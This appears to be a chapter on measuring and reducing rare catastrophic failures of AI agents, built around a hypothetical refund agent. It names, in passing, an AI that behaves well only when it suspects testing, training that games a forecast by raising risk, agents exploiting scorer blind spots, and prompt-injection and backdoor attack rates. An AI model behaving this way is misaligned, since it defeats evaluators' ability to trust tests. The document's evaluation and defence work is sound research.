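An enforced limit is the strongest protection against the failures it covers because it doesn't depend on estimating a very small probability. It doesn't prevent other failures. B could still lose a million dollars through 2,000 wrongful refunds of 500 dollars each, or send a customer's bank details to a stranger without making any payment.

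## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Expected shortfall gives refund agent B's million-dollar payments plenty of weight, but only if one happens during the test. In the nine out of ten 1,000-run tests that include no such payment, the ten largest losses are 10 dollars each, so the 99 percent expected shortfall comes out at 10 dollars, the same as A's. If one large payment does occur, the figure is

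(1,000,000 + 9 × 10) / 10 = 100,009 dollars

The true value is about 10,010 dollars, so the result is either about a thousand times too low or at least about ten times too high. The tester can do more runs, or use other information to estimate the rate of a failure that hasn't happened yet.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails catastrophically with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough clean runs that an agent with rate p would have had at most a 5 percent chance of producing them:

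(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small p the bottom is close to −p, so

n ≥ 3/p, approximately

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

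Ruling out a rate like B's therefore takes about 30,000 clean runs, or three days of the retailer's requests. The confidence level means an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would pass such a test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance the agent is safe.

Agents with failure rates below the limit often fail this test too. An agent with a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has about a 78 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30,000 runs. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim, and the tester has to choose that rule before testing begins.

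Most agent tests are far smaller. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks in the Princeton study would make 130 runs. If none of them contained a catastrophic failure, the 95 percent limit on the rate would be about 2.3 percent. At 10,000 requests a day, that allows up to 230 catastrophes a day. The limit is too low if runs of the same task tend to end the same way. If they always do, the 130 runs contain only 26 independent results, and the limit rises to about 11 percent.

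Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has worked perfectly so far will go on doing so. For an observer who starts with no beliefs about the failure rate, they calculated that after a failure-free period t₀, the chance of getting through a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. If we count requests instead of hours, 30,000 requests without a catastrophe give the retailer an even chance of handling another 30,000 without one. If it wants a 95 percent chance, that chance covers only the next 1,580 or so requests, which is less than four hours' work.

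Littlewood and Strigini's method allows a buyer with good reason to expect a low failure rate to be more confident. But they show that if the buyer needs a typical time to failure of a million hours and tests for only a thousand, nearly all the confidence has to come from what the buyer believed before testing. A vendor's record provides only limited confidence. If its last six products all met a strict limit and the buyer knows nothing else, their formula gives the seventh a 7 in 8 chance of meeting it, provided the new product is comparable with the old ones.

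### Rates that no test can reach

Some industries need failure rates much lower than 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system whose probability of failing on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. They calculated that a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait would be 114 years.

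Such a strict requirement can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that at a rate of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The argument applies less strongly to agents, because it depends on how fast a tester can work. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second, and testers can't run it much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli also considered a system that receives one input a month but needs only a tenth of a second to process it, which would take 16 days to test. A refund agent is in between, since the retailer can run thousands of copies at once. If each run costs a dollar, including the cost of checking the result, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 costs about 30,000 dollars, far less than one of B's mistakes costs.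 Ruling out a rate of 1 in a billion would cost 3 billion dollars. For agents that work for eight hours on each task, even 30,000 runs may be too expensive.

Changing an agent can also make earlier evidence worthless. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair may introduce a new fault of any severity, so developers can trust the repaired program as much as before only after running it for a long time again. Removing faults one at a time also helps less and less, because the faults that cause errors most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

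Butler and Finelli tested whether a trend could replace the missing runs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent over six successive bugs. Extending that trend, they estimated that programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have several programs do the same job and compare their answers. If B makes a bad payment once in 10,000 requests and a second agent misses one bad payment in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected bad payment in a million requests. This is correct only if the second agent is no more likely to be wrong when B is. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often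 than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. A forged invoice that fools B may well fool the second agent too, so the combined rate could be close to 1 in 10,000. The retailer can check this by testing the second agent on bad payments that B has already made.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but also states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that "extrapolation from feasible amounts of testing is dangerous." Researchers have since tried such extrapolation with language models. Unlike testers in 1993, they can often measure how close a model came to a failure, because a language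 model assigns a probability to everything it might write.

### Extrapolating from near misses

B's failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could arise in two ways. Every request might carry the same small risk of failure because the model makes random choices as it writes. Or one request in 10,000 might be of a kind that B always gets wrong, such as a refund in a foreign currency. The pass rate and expected shortfall would be the same in both cases, but a near miss on an ordinary request can be a warning sign only of the first.

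Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a method that uses near misses to forecast the worst input in a large deployment:

1. For each test input, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a risk score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each one to the logarithm of the fraction of inputs that score at least as high.
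4. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n and read off the score. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n inputs.

The method relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that shows the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one that produces a straight line on this scale.

Suppose that for a new refund agent, 1 request in 100 has at least a 10⁻⁴ chance of producing a ruinous payment, and 1 in 1,000 has at least a 10⁻³ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, so it is three quarters of what it was. On a straight-line extrapolation, it falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of requests, to 2.25 at 10,000 requests and 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would therefore have about a 2 percent chance of producing a ruinous payment. The retailer could make this forecast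 from 1,000 requests without having seen any ruinous payments.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models and their untuned base versions would give a particular harmful answer. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were that close.

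The remaining forecasts could be far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. For the average to be that high, the worst 28 percent of forecasts must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, even if the other 72 percent were all off by a full factor of ten. Most of these errors concern tiny probabilities, though, and the average absolute differences in probability were all below 0.02. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

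Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n requests produces the harmful answer when each gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This figure can be high even when no single request is very risky. A retailer would probably care more about it than about the risk of its riskiest request, since a single bad payment could ruin the business, whichever request causes it.

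The method did worse in a later test on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applied it to prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations that had been marked as toxic. The risk score depended on the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, which the paper presents as an unusually large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 other prompts.

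The eleven models belong to two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and the prompts came from one collection, so the results are not eleven separate confirmations. But chance is unlikely to explain the low forecasts, because chance errors in this method usually make its forecasts too high. The paper identifies two other causes. The line may curve upwards beyond the test data, or the larger set may contain a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. In one of the paper's constructed experiments, 0.32 percent of the prompts belonged to an especially dangerous kind. A test set of 44 usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

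This is the version of B that fails on foreign currencies. If how it handles dollar refunds is unrelated to how it handles yen, no curve fitted to the dollar refunds can predict the loss. For each substance, Jones and colleagues used requests that one model wrote from one set of instructions. Those requests were probably more alike than requests from thousands of customers would be, which may help explain why the team's forecasts did better.

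### Sampling from an unsafe copy

The near-miss method needs the probability of failure on each input, which can take a lot of computation to measure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that checking only one answer per request can miss many failures. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get round the training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0 percent got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

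The 74 percent is a share of requests, and most answers to those requests may still have been harmless. A request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63 percent chance of being counted. The result is also sensitive to mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would count 63 percent of requests that got only harmless answers. If its false alarms were evenly spread, they can't have been more common than about 2 in 100,000 on Olmo's answers, because otherwise Olmo's figure would be higher. They would have to be about seven times as common on Llama's answers to account for the whole 74 percent.

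To avoid generating 10,000 answers per request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activations, calculated from the difference between its activations on safe and unsafe examples. The copy gives harmful answers much more often. They then correct for this by weighting each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the copy:

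estimated probability = (1/k) × sum over harmful answers of (probability under the original / probability under the copy)

where k is the number of answers drawn from the copy. Suppose there is only one possible harmful answer, which the original writes once in 10,000 times and the copy once in five. Each time it appears, it counts as 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 answers from the copy it appears about 100 times, for a total of 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives back 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, there would be a 95 percent chance of seeing no harmful answer at all.

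In practice there are countless harmful answers, and the copy may often write ones that the original would hardly ever write. These answers get weights close to zero, so the few answers with large weights largely determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the copy's probabilities with the original's, or by having the copy write only the beginning of an answer before the original takes over. They choose the settings automatically using a tenth of the requests. With these adjustments, their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

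The researchers could check the method only down to about that level, because they compared it against 10,000 ordinary answers per request. Some published estimates are far lower. One request to Microsoft's Phi-4 has an estimated harm probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to verify by sampling.

Small changes of wording also had large effects. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round the safety training. Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in 8 million. For the most dangerous rewrite, which used "stances" instead of "attitudes", it was 28 percent. A tester who knows the exact risk of one request therefore knows little about the risk when the next customer asks for the same thing in other words.

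Angell and colleagues argue that testers can account for failures too rare to appear in a test by estimating the risk of many requests. They used 30 percent of the rewritten requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. But they divided the rewrites at random, so nearly every original request must have had versions in both groups. The test therefore measured how well known requests predict rewordings of themselves, which is easier than predicting a new kind of request.

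### Searching for failures

Most random tests cover cases the agent handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind tried to find the hard ones, using a simulated car that had to avoid walls and a simulated human body that had to stay standing. After training, the body fell about once in 110,000 attempts. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 330,000 random attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the 300,000 attempts used to train it.

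Falls were so rare that they provided almost no data on what causes them. Uesato and colleagues instead used records from earlier in training, when the agent fell much more often, and trained a second network on them to predict the chance of failure from each starting position. They then drew many starting positions at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. Random testing typically needed 198 times as many attempts as this method to find a failure for the car, and 3,100 times as many for the body.

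The same predictor can help estimate how often failures happen. The tester chooses risky starting positions more often than they naturally occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate, as Angell and colleagues do with answers. If the predictor is poor, the tester will need more attempts, but the estimate is still right on average as long as every position that can lead to failure has some chance of being chosen.

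The search is efficient, though, only if earlier agents fail in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues say their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like those in the training records. For example, refund agent A never made a million-dollar payment, so a predictor trained on A's failures would direct a search for B's failures towards requests where nobody replied in time.

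Later researchers have applied these ideas to language models, where search usually means looking for prompts that get round a model's safety training. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. They picked the more productive option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always making the more common choice. Angell and colleagues similarly suggest using their own estimates to guide the search towards wordings that raise the risk. They also describe recent work by Dorman and colleagues, who draw rare outputs directly from a small story-writing model with a method that needs no unsafe copy.

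Search alone shows that a failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in use, and can miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs. A retailer that finds a request on which B pays out a million dollars should fix the fault, however rare such requests are. To decide whether B is safe enough to use, the retailer also has to know how often customers send them.

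### Estimating risk from a model's internals

All of these methods run the agent and observe what it does. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, has proposed estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. Its main reason is that an AI system with harmful aims might behave well whenever it suspects a test. Such a system would probably still misjudge the situation on rare occasions, so it would be more likely to act catastrophically than a harmless one, even if no test ever caught it.

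The proposal starts with a detector, itself a neural network, that outputs 1 if an action would be catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The researchers attach the detector to the end of the model to make one larger network. They then describe the inputs by a probability distribution, use it to approximate the distribution of the first layer's values, use that to approximate the second layer's, and continue to the last layer. The probability of a 1 in the final distribution is the estimated probability of a catastrophic action.

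The simplest version describes each layer by a bell-shaped distribution with the right averages and correlations. Another version describes each layer as a sum of features that vary independently. If a catastrophe requires 20 features to be active at once, and each is active 1 percent of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. This estimate is reliable only if the features are independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli warned against. If the 20 features always occur together, the true probability is 1 percent.

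The center reports that its methods had not beaten importance sampling in its experiments, and that it doesn't know how to build a detector that catches most catastrophes while still letting a useful system work. A description that fits a network's ordinary behaviour well may ignore the features that matter in a catastrophe, because those features are almost never active. This work is still research, and a company can't yet use it to choose an agent.

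### From single answers to long runs

Most of the experiments on language models test a single answer to a single prompt. In a long run, an agent may make hundreds of decisions, and what it sees at each step depends on its earlier decisions and on how customers, databases and websites respond.

The rule of three also applies to agents, because it needs only a count of independent runs and a scorer that recognises a catastrophe. Extrapolation works too if the tester can find a suitable risk score. Jones and colleagues took a small step in this direction by asking a model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under thousands of different instructions. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 on the questions that matter here, where no bad choice had been likely during the test. They caution that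 a model's answers may not reflect its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applies the method to an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps, and describes this as probably the first use outside language models. Its risk score is how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one, so it measures both how likely a failure is and how bad it is. In some versions of the experiment, the tester estimated the score from only one to sixteen attempts per grid. For B, the retailer could use the probability that the model approves a payment, multiplied by the amount. But that score would miss a run in which B went wrong twenty steps earlier and then approved the payment with full confidence, unless the retailer repeated the whole run many times.

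Importance sampling has a more serious problem with long runs. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations in which a simulated user supplies the replies and a run's weight is the product of the weights at every turn. They haven't tested it, and the product of many weights quickly becomes unstable. If each step's weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, it averages 1, but after 50 steps the typical run's weight is below 0.001 and a few runs have enormous weights. The tester would then need about 70,000 times as many runs to get the same precision as if every weight were 1. Changing the model's behaviour only at the few steps where a large payment is possible would reduce the problem. The tester would also need a well-isolated place to run an agent deliberately made unsafe, and access to the model's internal workings. Companies that sell closed models seldom give that access.

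Uesato and colleagues' search should transfer most easily, since they designed it for agents and it uses only starting conditions and a record of which runs failed. The starting conditions are hard to describe, however, because a refund request can contain any text and refer to any customer record, whereas a simulated body has a limited set of standing positions. The tester needs a program that generates realistic requests, and the search can't find a failure that depends on something the program never produces.

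Apart from the grid experiment, these methods estimate only how often a failure happens, so the tester has to work out its severity separately. The retailer can account for severity by estimating the probability of losing more than 1,000 dollars, then more than 100,000, then more than a million. Each estimate gives a point on the frequency-severity curve.

### Conditions that the test left out

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same source, and say they did not study what happens when the sources differ. Littlewood and Strigini had raised the same problem for ordinary software. They wrote that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

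If a share s of requests comes from conditions that the test left out, the overall rate of catastrophic failure is

(1 − s) × r + s × u

where r is the rate under the tested conditions and u is the rate under the new ones. With 30,000 clean runs, the retailer can claim that r is below 1 in 10,000. But suppose it then starts selling abroad, 1 request in 5,000 is in a currency that B has never handled, and B makes a ruinous payment on half of these. The new requests alone add 1 catastrophe in 10,000. Since u could be anything up to 1, the retailer can't claim an overall rate below 1 in 10,000 unless it has some reason to think that unfamiliar requests are rarer than that, or that B handles them safely.

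A small difference between test and deployment can make a forecast of rare failures inaccurate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proves that even when two sets of conditions are arbitrarily similar by two standard measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount if the deployment is large enough. When the researchers drew the test prompts from only the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the other kinds, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

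People also change their behavior when they find an agent's weaknesses. A customer who discovers by accident that a certain wording gets a huge refund may use it again and tell others, so wording that appeared in one in a million requests during the test could become common within days.

Testing under realistic conditions before release and continuing to measure afterwards both reduce these risks. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest risk scores during deployment and using them to forecast how much longer the system can run at low risk. Because these scores come from real requests, the forecast can adjust as customers change, but it still can't warn of a failure that isn't preceded by near misses.

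For B's large payments, the retailer would do better to have staff approve every refund above 500 dollars, so that B can work on real requests without making a ruinous payment. Three days of normal business would then supply 30,000 runs, and the staff would record every attempt at a million-dollar refund. At B's true rate, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

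## What happens when tail-sensitive measures become targets

Once the retailer can estimate how much agent B's worst runs cost, its developers will try to lower that figure, just as they tried to raise the pass rate. Deleting the confirmation step that made agent A safe would raise expected shortfall, but it would not lower the pass rate. In Basak and Shapiro's calculations, a limit on expected losses also worked better than a percentile limit. However, their investor knew the exact probability of every state, whereas a developer has to estimate the tail from a limited number of runs.

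### Learning from the worst runs

Companies often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model learns to get a high average reward from that second model. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Because the target is an average, many good answers can offset a few terrible ones.

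In 2024 Chaudhary and colleagues proposed a risk-averse version, which Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe and extend. The earlier method has the model write a set of answers, ranks them by reward and updates the model using the lowest. Liu and colleagues instead use the threshold formula for expected shortfall. Written for losses, each answer counts as

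v + max(L − v, 0) / f

where L is the answer's loss, f is the worst fraction of interest and v is a threshold that a small extra network learns for each prompt. Training moves v until a share f of the answers is worse than it, and changes the model to lower the average of the expression.

The best choice of f depends on the use. A small f suits medical advice but can make a model too cautious and less helpful in casual conversation. Liu and colleagues therefore train one model that takes f as a setting, so users can change it later. Adjusting some of the model's parameters according to f worked more reliably than stating f in the prompt. In tests on models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, they report that the adjustable model closely matched separate models trained for each value of f. All of these models are risk-averse, so the comparison doesn't show how much average quality a company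 gives up by choosing one.

Their training target is the expected shortfall of the answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts, which can understate the risk from a rare kind of request. Suppose every refund request carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million-dollar payment. Ignoring small losses, each request has a 99 percent expected shortfall of 10,000 dollars, so the average is also 10,000 dollars. If instead one request in 10,000 always goes wrong, that request has an expected shortfall of a million dollars and the others have none, so the average is only 100 dollars. The retailer's expected loss is the same in both cases. Calculating expected shortfall from the worst runs across all requests would avoid this problem.

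Learning from the worst fraction also wastes most of the data. For agent B with f at 1 percent, the right threshold is 10 dollars. A successful refund and a 10-dollar failure both count as 10 in the formula, while a million-dollar payment counts as about 100 million. Nine out of ten batches of 1,000 runs contain no large payment. In those batches, the roughly 970 successes and 30 10-dollar failures all count the same, so the agent learns nothing about which behaviour is better. In the remaining batches, one or two runs determine almost the whole update.

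A larger tail fraction helps only partly. At 5 percent, the threshold falls to zero and each 10-dollar failure counts as 200 dollars, so the agent can learn to avoid small failures. All successes still count the same, whether they came from careful checking or luck.

### Choosing the best of twenty versions

Errors in the estimated tail do more harm when a developer uses the estimate to choose between agents. Suppose the retailer has 20 versions of agent B, each with the same 1 in 10,000 chance of a million-dollar payment. It tests each version on 1,000 runs and picks the one with the lowest 95 percent expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 50 runs.

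About 18 of the 20 tests will include no large payment. In those tests, expected shortfall depends only on the number of 10-dollar failures, and the version with the fewest will probably score about 4 dollars, although its true expected shortfall is 2,006 dollars. Agent A, whose true figure is 10 dollars, would typically score between 9 and 10 dollars in the same test, so the retailer would buy a version of B.

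The expected shortfall of the chosen version is about 500 times the estimate from its test. When a buyer picks the luckiest of many agents by pass rate, the error is usually a few percentage points. Expected shortfall is more vulnerable because one run missing from the test can account for nearly all of it.

Longer tests help, but the more versions the retailer compares, the longer each test has to be. In a test of 30,000 runs, any given version of B has a 95 percent chance of making at least one large payment. With 20 versions, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one makes no large payment during its test, and that version will win. Reducing this chance to 5 percent would take about 60,000 runs per version, or 1.2 million in all.

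Choosing a version on the short tests and giving only the winner 30,000 new runs takes much less testing. The second test is fair because the retailer did not use its results to choose the winner. But if the winner fails and the retailer moves on to the next version, each additional candidate raises the chance that one will pass by luck. Training on a fixed set of recorded runs has the same weakness, and it can search through far more than 20 versions.

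### A risk budget for each run

A developer can also leave the model alone and limit what it does while it works. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* gives each run a budget of risk points, normally 20, which all of its steps share. Before a step, the system does the following:

1. It samples 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action and gives each one a risk cost.
2. It averages the costliest 5 percent, with more weight on the worst.
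3. If the result is below the remaining budget, the agent may go ahead. If it equals the budget, the agent takes the step and then stops.
4. If the result is above the budget, the system rejects the action and asks for another. After about three failed attempts it ends the run with a safe standard reply.

A risky early step leaves less of the risk budget for later steps, so an agent can't pass a series of separate checks while the total risk builds up.

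The paper tests this mainly against attackers who try to make an agent do something harmful. The following figures from Agent Security Bench are the shares of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four language models:

| Type of attack | No defence | With the risk budget |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions added to the user's request | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Instructions hidden in other material | 48.6% | 29.7% |
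| Backdoors | 85.2% | 35.2% |

The agents did about as well as before on tasks without an attack. On a second benchmark, AgentDojo, the defence cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 47.5 to 3.9 percent, while the share of tasks completed rose from 56.7 to 63.3 percent. On a third, Agent-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 0.625 to 0.908. The whole process took 2.34 times as much computation as running the agent without a defence.

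Focusing on the tail seems to matter. When the researchers replaced the tail average with an ordinary average, the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-4o rose from 40.4 to 71.8 percent. The same budget of 20 became a looser limit, because an ordinary average is never higher than the average of the worst outcomes, and this may explain part of the rise.

These results are success rates, so an attack that sends one embarrassing email counts as much as one that empties an account. They also depend on the risk costs, which come from hand-written rules and a language model, GPT-5 mini. The rules check a tool's name for words such as "send", "payment" and "delete", and check the inputs the agent gives it for personal data and outside addresses. They then multiply a base cost by factors for actions such as writing data or doing something irreversible.

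A tool called "send_payment" contains two of the danger words, which gives it a base cost of 12. The factor for sending raises this to 21.6, more than the whole budget, before GPT-5 mini's rating adjusts the result. A tool called "issue_refund" contains none of the paper's example danger words, so its base cost would be 2. The rules also don't account for the amount of money, so they would assign the same cost to Agent B's 10-dollar and million-dollar refunds. Only GPT-5 mini's rating could differ between the two.

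The paper reports that wrongly changing 10 percent of the scores at random raised average attack success only slightly, from 45.2 to 45.6 percent. Occasional mistakes like these mostly cancel out over 200 samples. But training an agent to finish more tasks within the budget would reward it for finding actions that the scorer consistently underrates, and averaging more samples doesn't correct a consistent mistake.

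A further table doesn't measure how accurate the scorer is, because its error rates are calculated from other results. Its figure for harmless cases wrongly flagged by the defence on AgentDojo, 36.7 percent, is 100 minus the percentage of tasks completed. Its figure for dangerous cases missed, 3.9 percent, is the rate of successful attacks. Calculated this way, an agent with no defence wrongly flags 43.3 percent of harmless cases, although it can't flag anything.

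### The cheapest system that meets a limit

Another approach treats the limit as fixed and looks for the cheapest system that meets it. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of this kind, CCPO, which combines a cheap language model with an expensive one to answer questions. After each round, a small trained network decides whether to accept the cheap model's answer, accept the expensive model's answer or try again, for up to four rounds. The paper contains no bound on catastrophic failures, although the survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* credits CCPO with one.

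The system may keep more than one answer. It has to minimise the fees for using the models, subject to

P(the answers include the correct one, or neither model ever found it) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the allowed share of misses, such as 10 percent. On two sets of questions, Si and colleagues cut costs by up to 30 percent compared with other cost-saving methods while keeping to the limit.

This constraint counts misses without weighing their consequences. A question that neither model can answer doesn't count as a miss, though it might be the most dangerous kind. If the retailer applied a similar 10 percent limit to refunds, agent B would meet it easily, even with all its million-dollar payments. An optimiser under such a limit can also save money by neglecting the cases that are most expensive to get right, much as Basak and Shapiro's investor left the worst states uninsured.

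*READY or Not* (2026) comes closer to what the survey describes. It studies companies that let an agent finish a case and then either accept the result or send it to a person for review. The company picks the lowest-cost review rule that meets a reliability target, "together with any additional workflow-specific risk constraint." The retailer could use the extra constraint to limit large losses. The method also fixes the chosen rule before testing it against the real target, which guards against picking a rule that did well by chance. But if a person reviews a refund only after the agent has finished, the payment system must hold the money until the review is done.

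### Training a model to fail predictably

Forecasts of rare failures can also become a training target. Jones and colleagues forecast failures in deployment by drawing a line through the highest risk scores. When that line predicts poorly, researchers usually try to improve the forecasting method. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* instead changes the model so that the line fits.

In training, the researchers repeatedly divide a large set of inputs at random into a small group, which stands for the test, and a large one, which stands for deployment. They forecast the large group's highest scores from the small group and compare the forecasts with the actual scores. The training loss is

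sum over the highest ranks j of wⱼ × (forecast scoreⱼ − actual scoreⱼ)²

where the weights wⱼ give each tenfold increase in deployment size equal importance. Training can reduce this loss by changing the scores in either group.

That freedom is dangerous because a model can make a low forecast come true by raising the risk in the small group. In one run with no safeguard and the same division of inputs throughout, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the bad behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

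The main safeguard blocks any part of an update that would raise a risk score. If an actual score is above its forecast, training can lower the actual score but can't raise the scores behind the forecast. All the scores depend on the same model, so lowering one can still raise another. The researchers also measure the risk afterwards.

They tested the method in two settings. In the first, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, has a secret password that it must never reveal, and each input tries to extract it. The risk score depends on the probability that the reply begins with the password. The second is the grid with traps from the previous section. Each figure below shows how many times smaller the squared forecast error became on new tasks:

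| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast afterwards | below 6 | 6 |
| Training only to lower risk or raise reward | below 6 | 15 |
| Training for accurate forecasts | about 60 | 14 |
| Training for accurate forecasts, then correcting them | about 75 | 52 |

On the grid, ordinary training improved the forecast as much as the new method did. The new method did better only when the researchers also corrected the forecasts, and even then ordinary training with the same correction reached 26. Neither setting showed a trade-off with safety. In the password game, both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. On the grid, the new method reduced the worst shortfall in reward by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for ordinary training.

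### Easier to measure, or fitted to the forecast

A smaller forecast error can come from a tail that follows the line better, or from one whose scores are closer together. If all the highest scores are nearly equal, even a badly fitting line can't miss by much. To separate the two effects, the researchers recalculated the improvement after stretching or shrinking the scores to a standard spread. They did this for a further set of experiments on a harder version of the password game and on toxic prompts from real users:

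| Training and prompts | Improvement | Improvement at standard spread |
|---|---|---|
| Main method, passwords | 185 | 0.20 |
| Main method, toxic prompts | 6.4 | 0.18 |
| Minimal change, passwords | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Minimal change, toxic prompts | 3.2 | 3.2 |

A value of 0.20 means the error became five times larger. By this measure, all of the main method's improvement came from narrowing the spread of the scores, and the line fit the shape of the tail less well than before. The paper describes the narrowing as a real gain in accuracy and the correction as one of several possible ones. Still, the large factors are poor evidence that the model's tail has become more regular.

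The minimal-change version gives better evidence. It lets a score that has fallen return towards its original value, penalises any rise above that value and limits changes in the spread. Its gains are much smaller, but most of them remain after the correction. It lowered the highest leak probability by only 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 44.5 for the main method. A developer who wants a safer model would prefer the main method, but the need to keep other tests of the model valid is a reason to choose the minimal-change version.

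Other checks address whether the model merely learned to reduce the errors of one forecasting method. In the harder password game, the main method also reduced the errors of five forecasting methods not used in training, by factors of 153 to 632. These five differed from the original in details such as how many scores they used, so narrowing the spread of scores would probably have reduced the errors of all of them.

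The risk score covers only the start of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. As a stronger check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, it leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the start. After training, it leaked in none. If the replies were independent, this rules out a leak rate above about 1 in 2,700 on those prompts with 95 percent confidence, but the sample is too small to confirm the far smaller probabilities that the risk score implies.

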